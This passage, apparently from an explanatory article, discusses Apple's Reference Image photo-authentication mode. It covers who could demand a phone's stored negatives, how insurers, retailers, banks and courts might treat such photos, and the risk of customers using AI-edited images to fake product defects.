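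The method would also need limits on who may ask for negatives. If an insurer paid claims faster when customers shared their negatives, customers would have a reason to share them and phone makers would have a reason to make sharing easy. A police officer at a checkpoint could then demand the same file. A filmer in danger would be safer if her phone could delete negatives immediately and sharing them always required a separate, clearly explained step.

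### Acceptance so far

As of early December 2026, no insurer appears to have announced that it accepts Reference Images or offers better terms for them. The mode had been available for less than three months, so this is weak evidence about what insurers will do. Notebookcheck suggested before the launch that the mode might help retailers whose customers use AI to add defects to photos of new products and ask for refunds. Retailers would face the same limits as car insurers, because a customer could photograph an edited image on a screen or break the product herself.

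Apple designed its Reference Image mode to show what a camera captured without identifying who held it. InfoQ reported that developers questioned whether checking people's identities was a suitable use for it. It is unclear whether any bank or court has accepted a Reference Image photo.

Courts have less need for a special policy, because American judges usually admit a photo on a witness's testimony. If the delivery firm produced evidence that the driver's photo was fake, her lawyer would want an expert to explain Apple's system, and might need a negative that her phone had erased months earlier.
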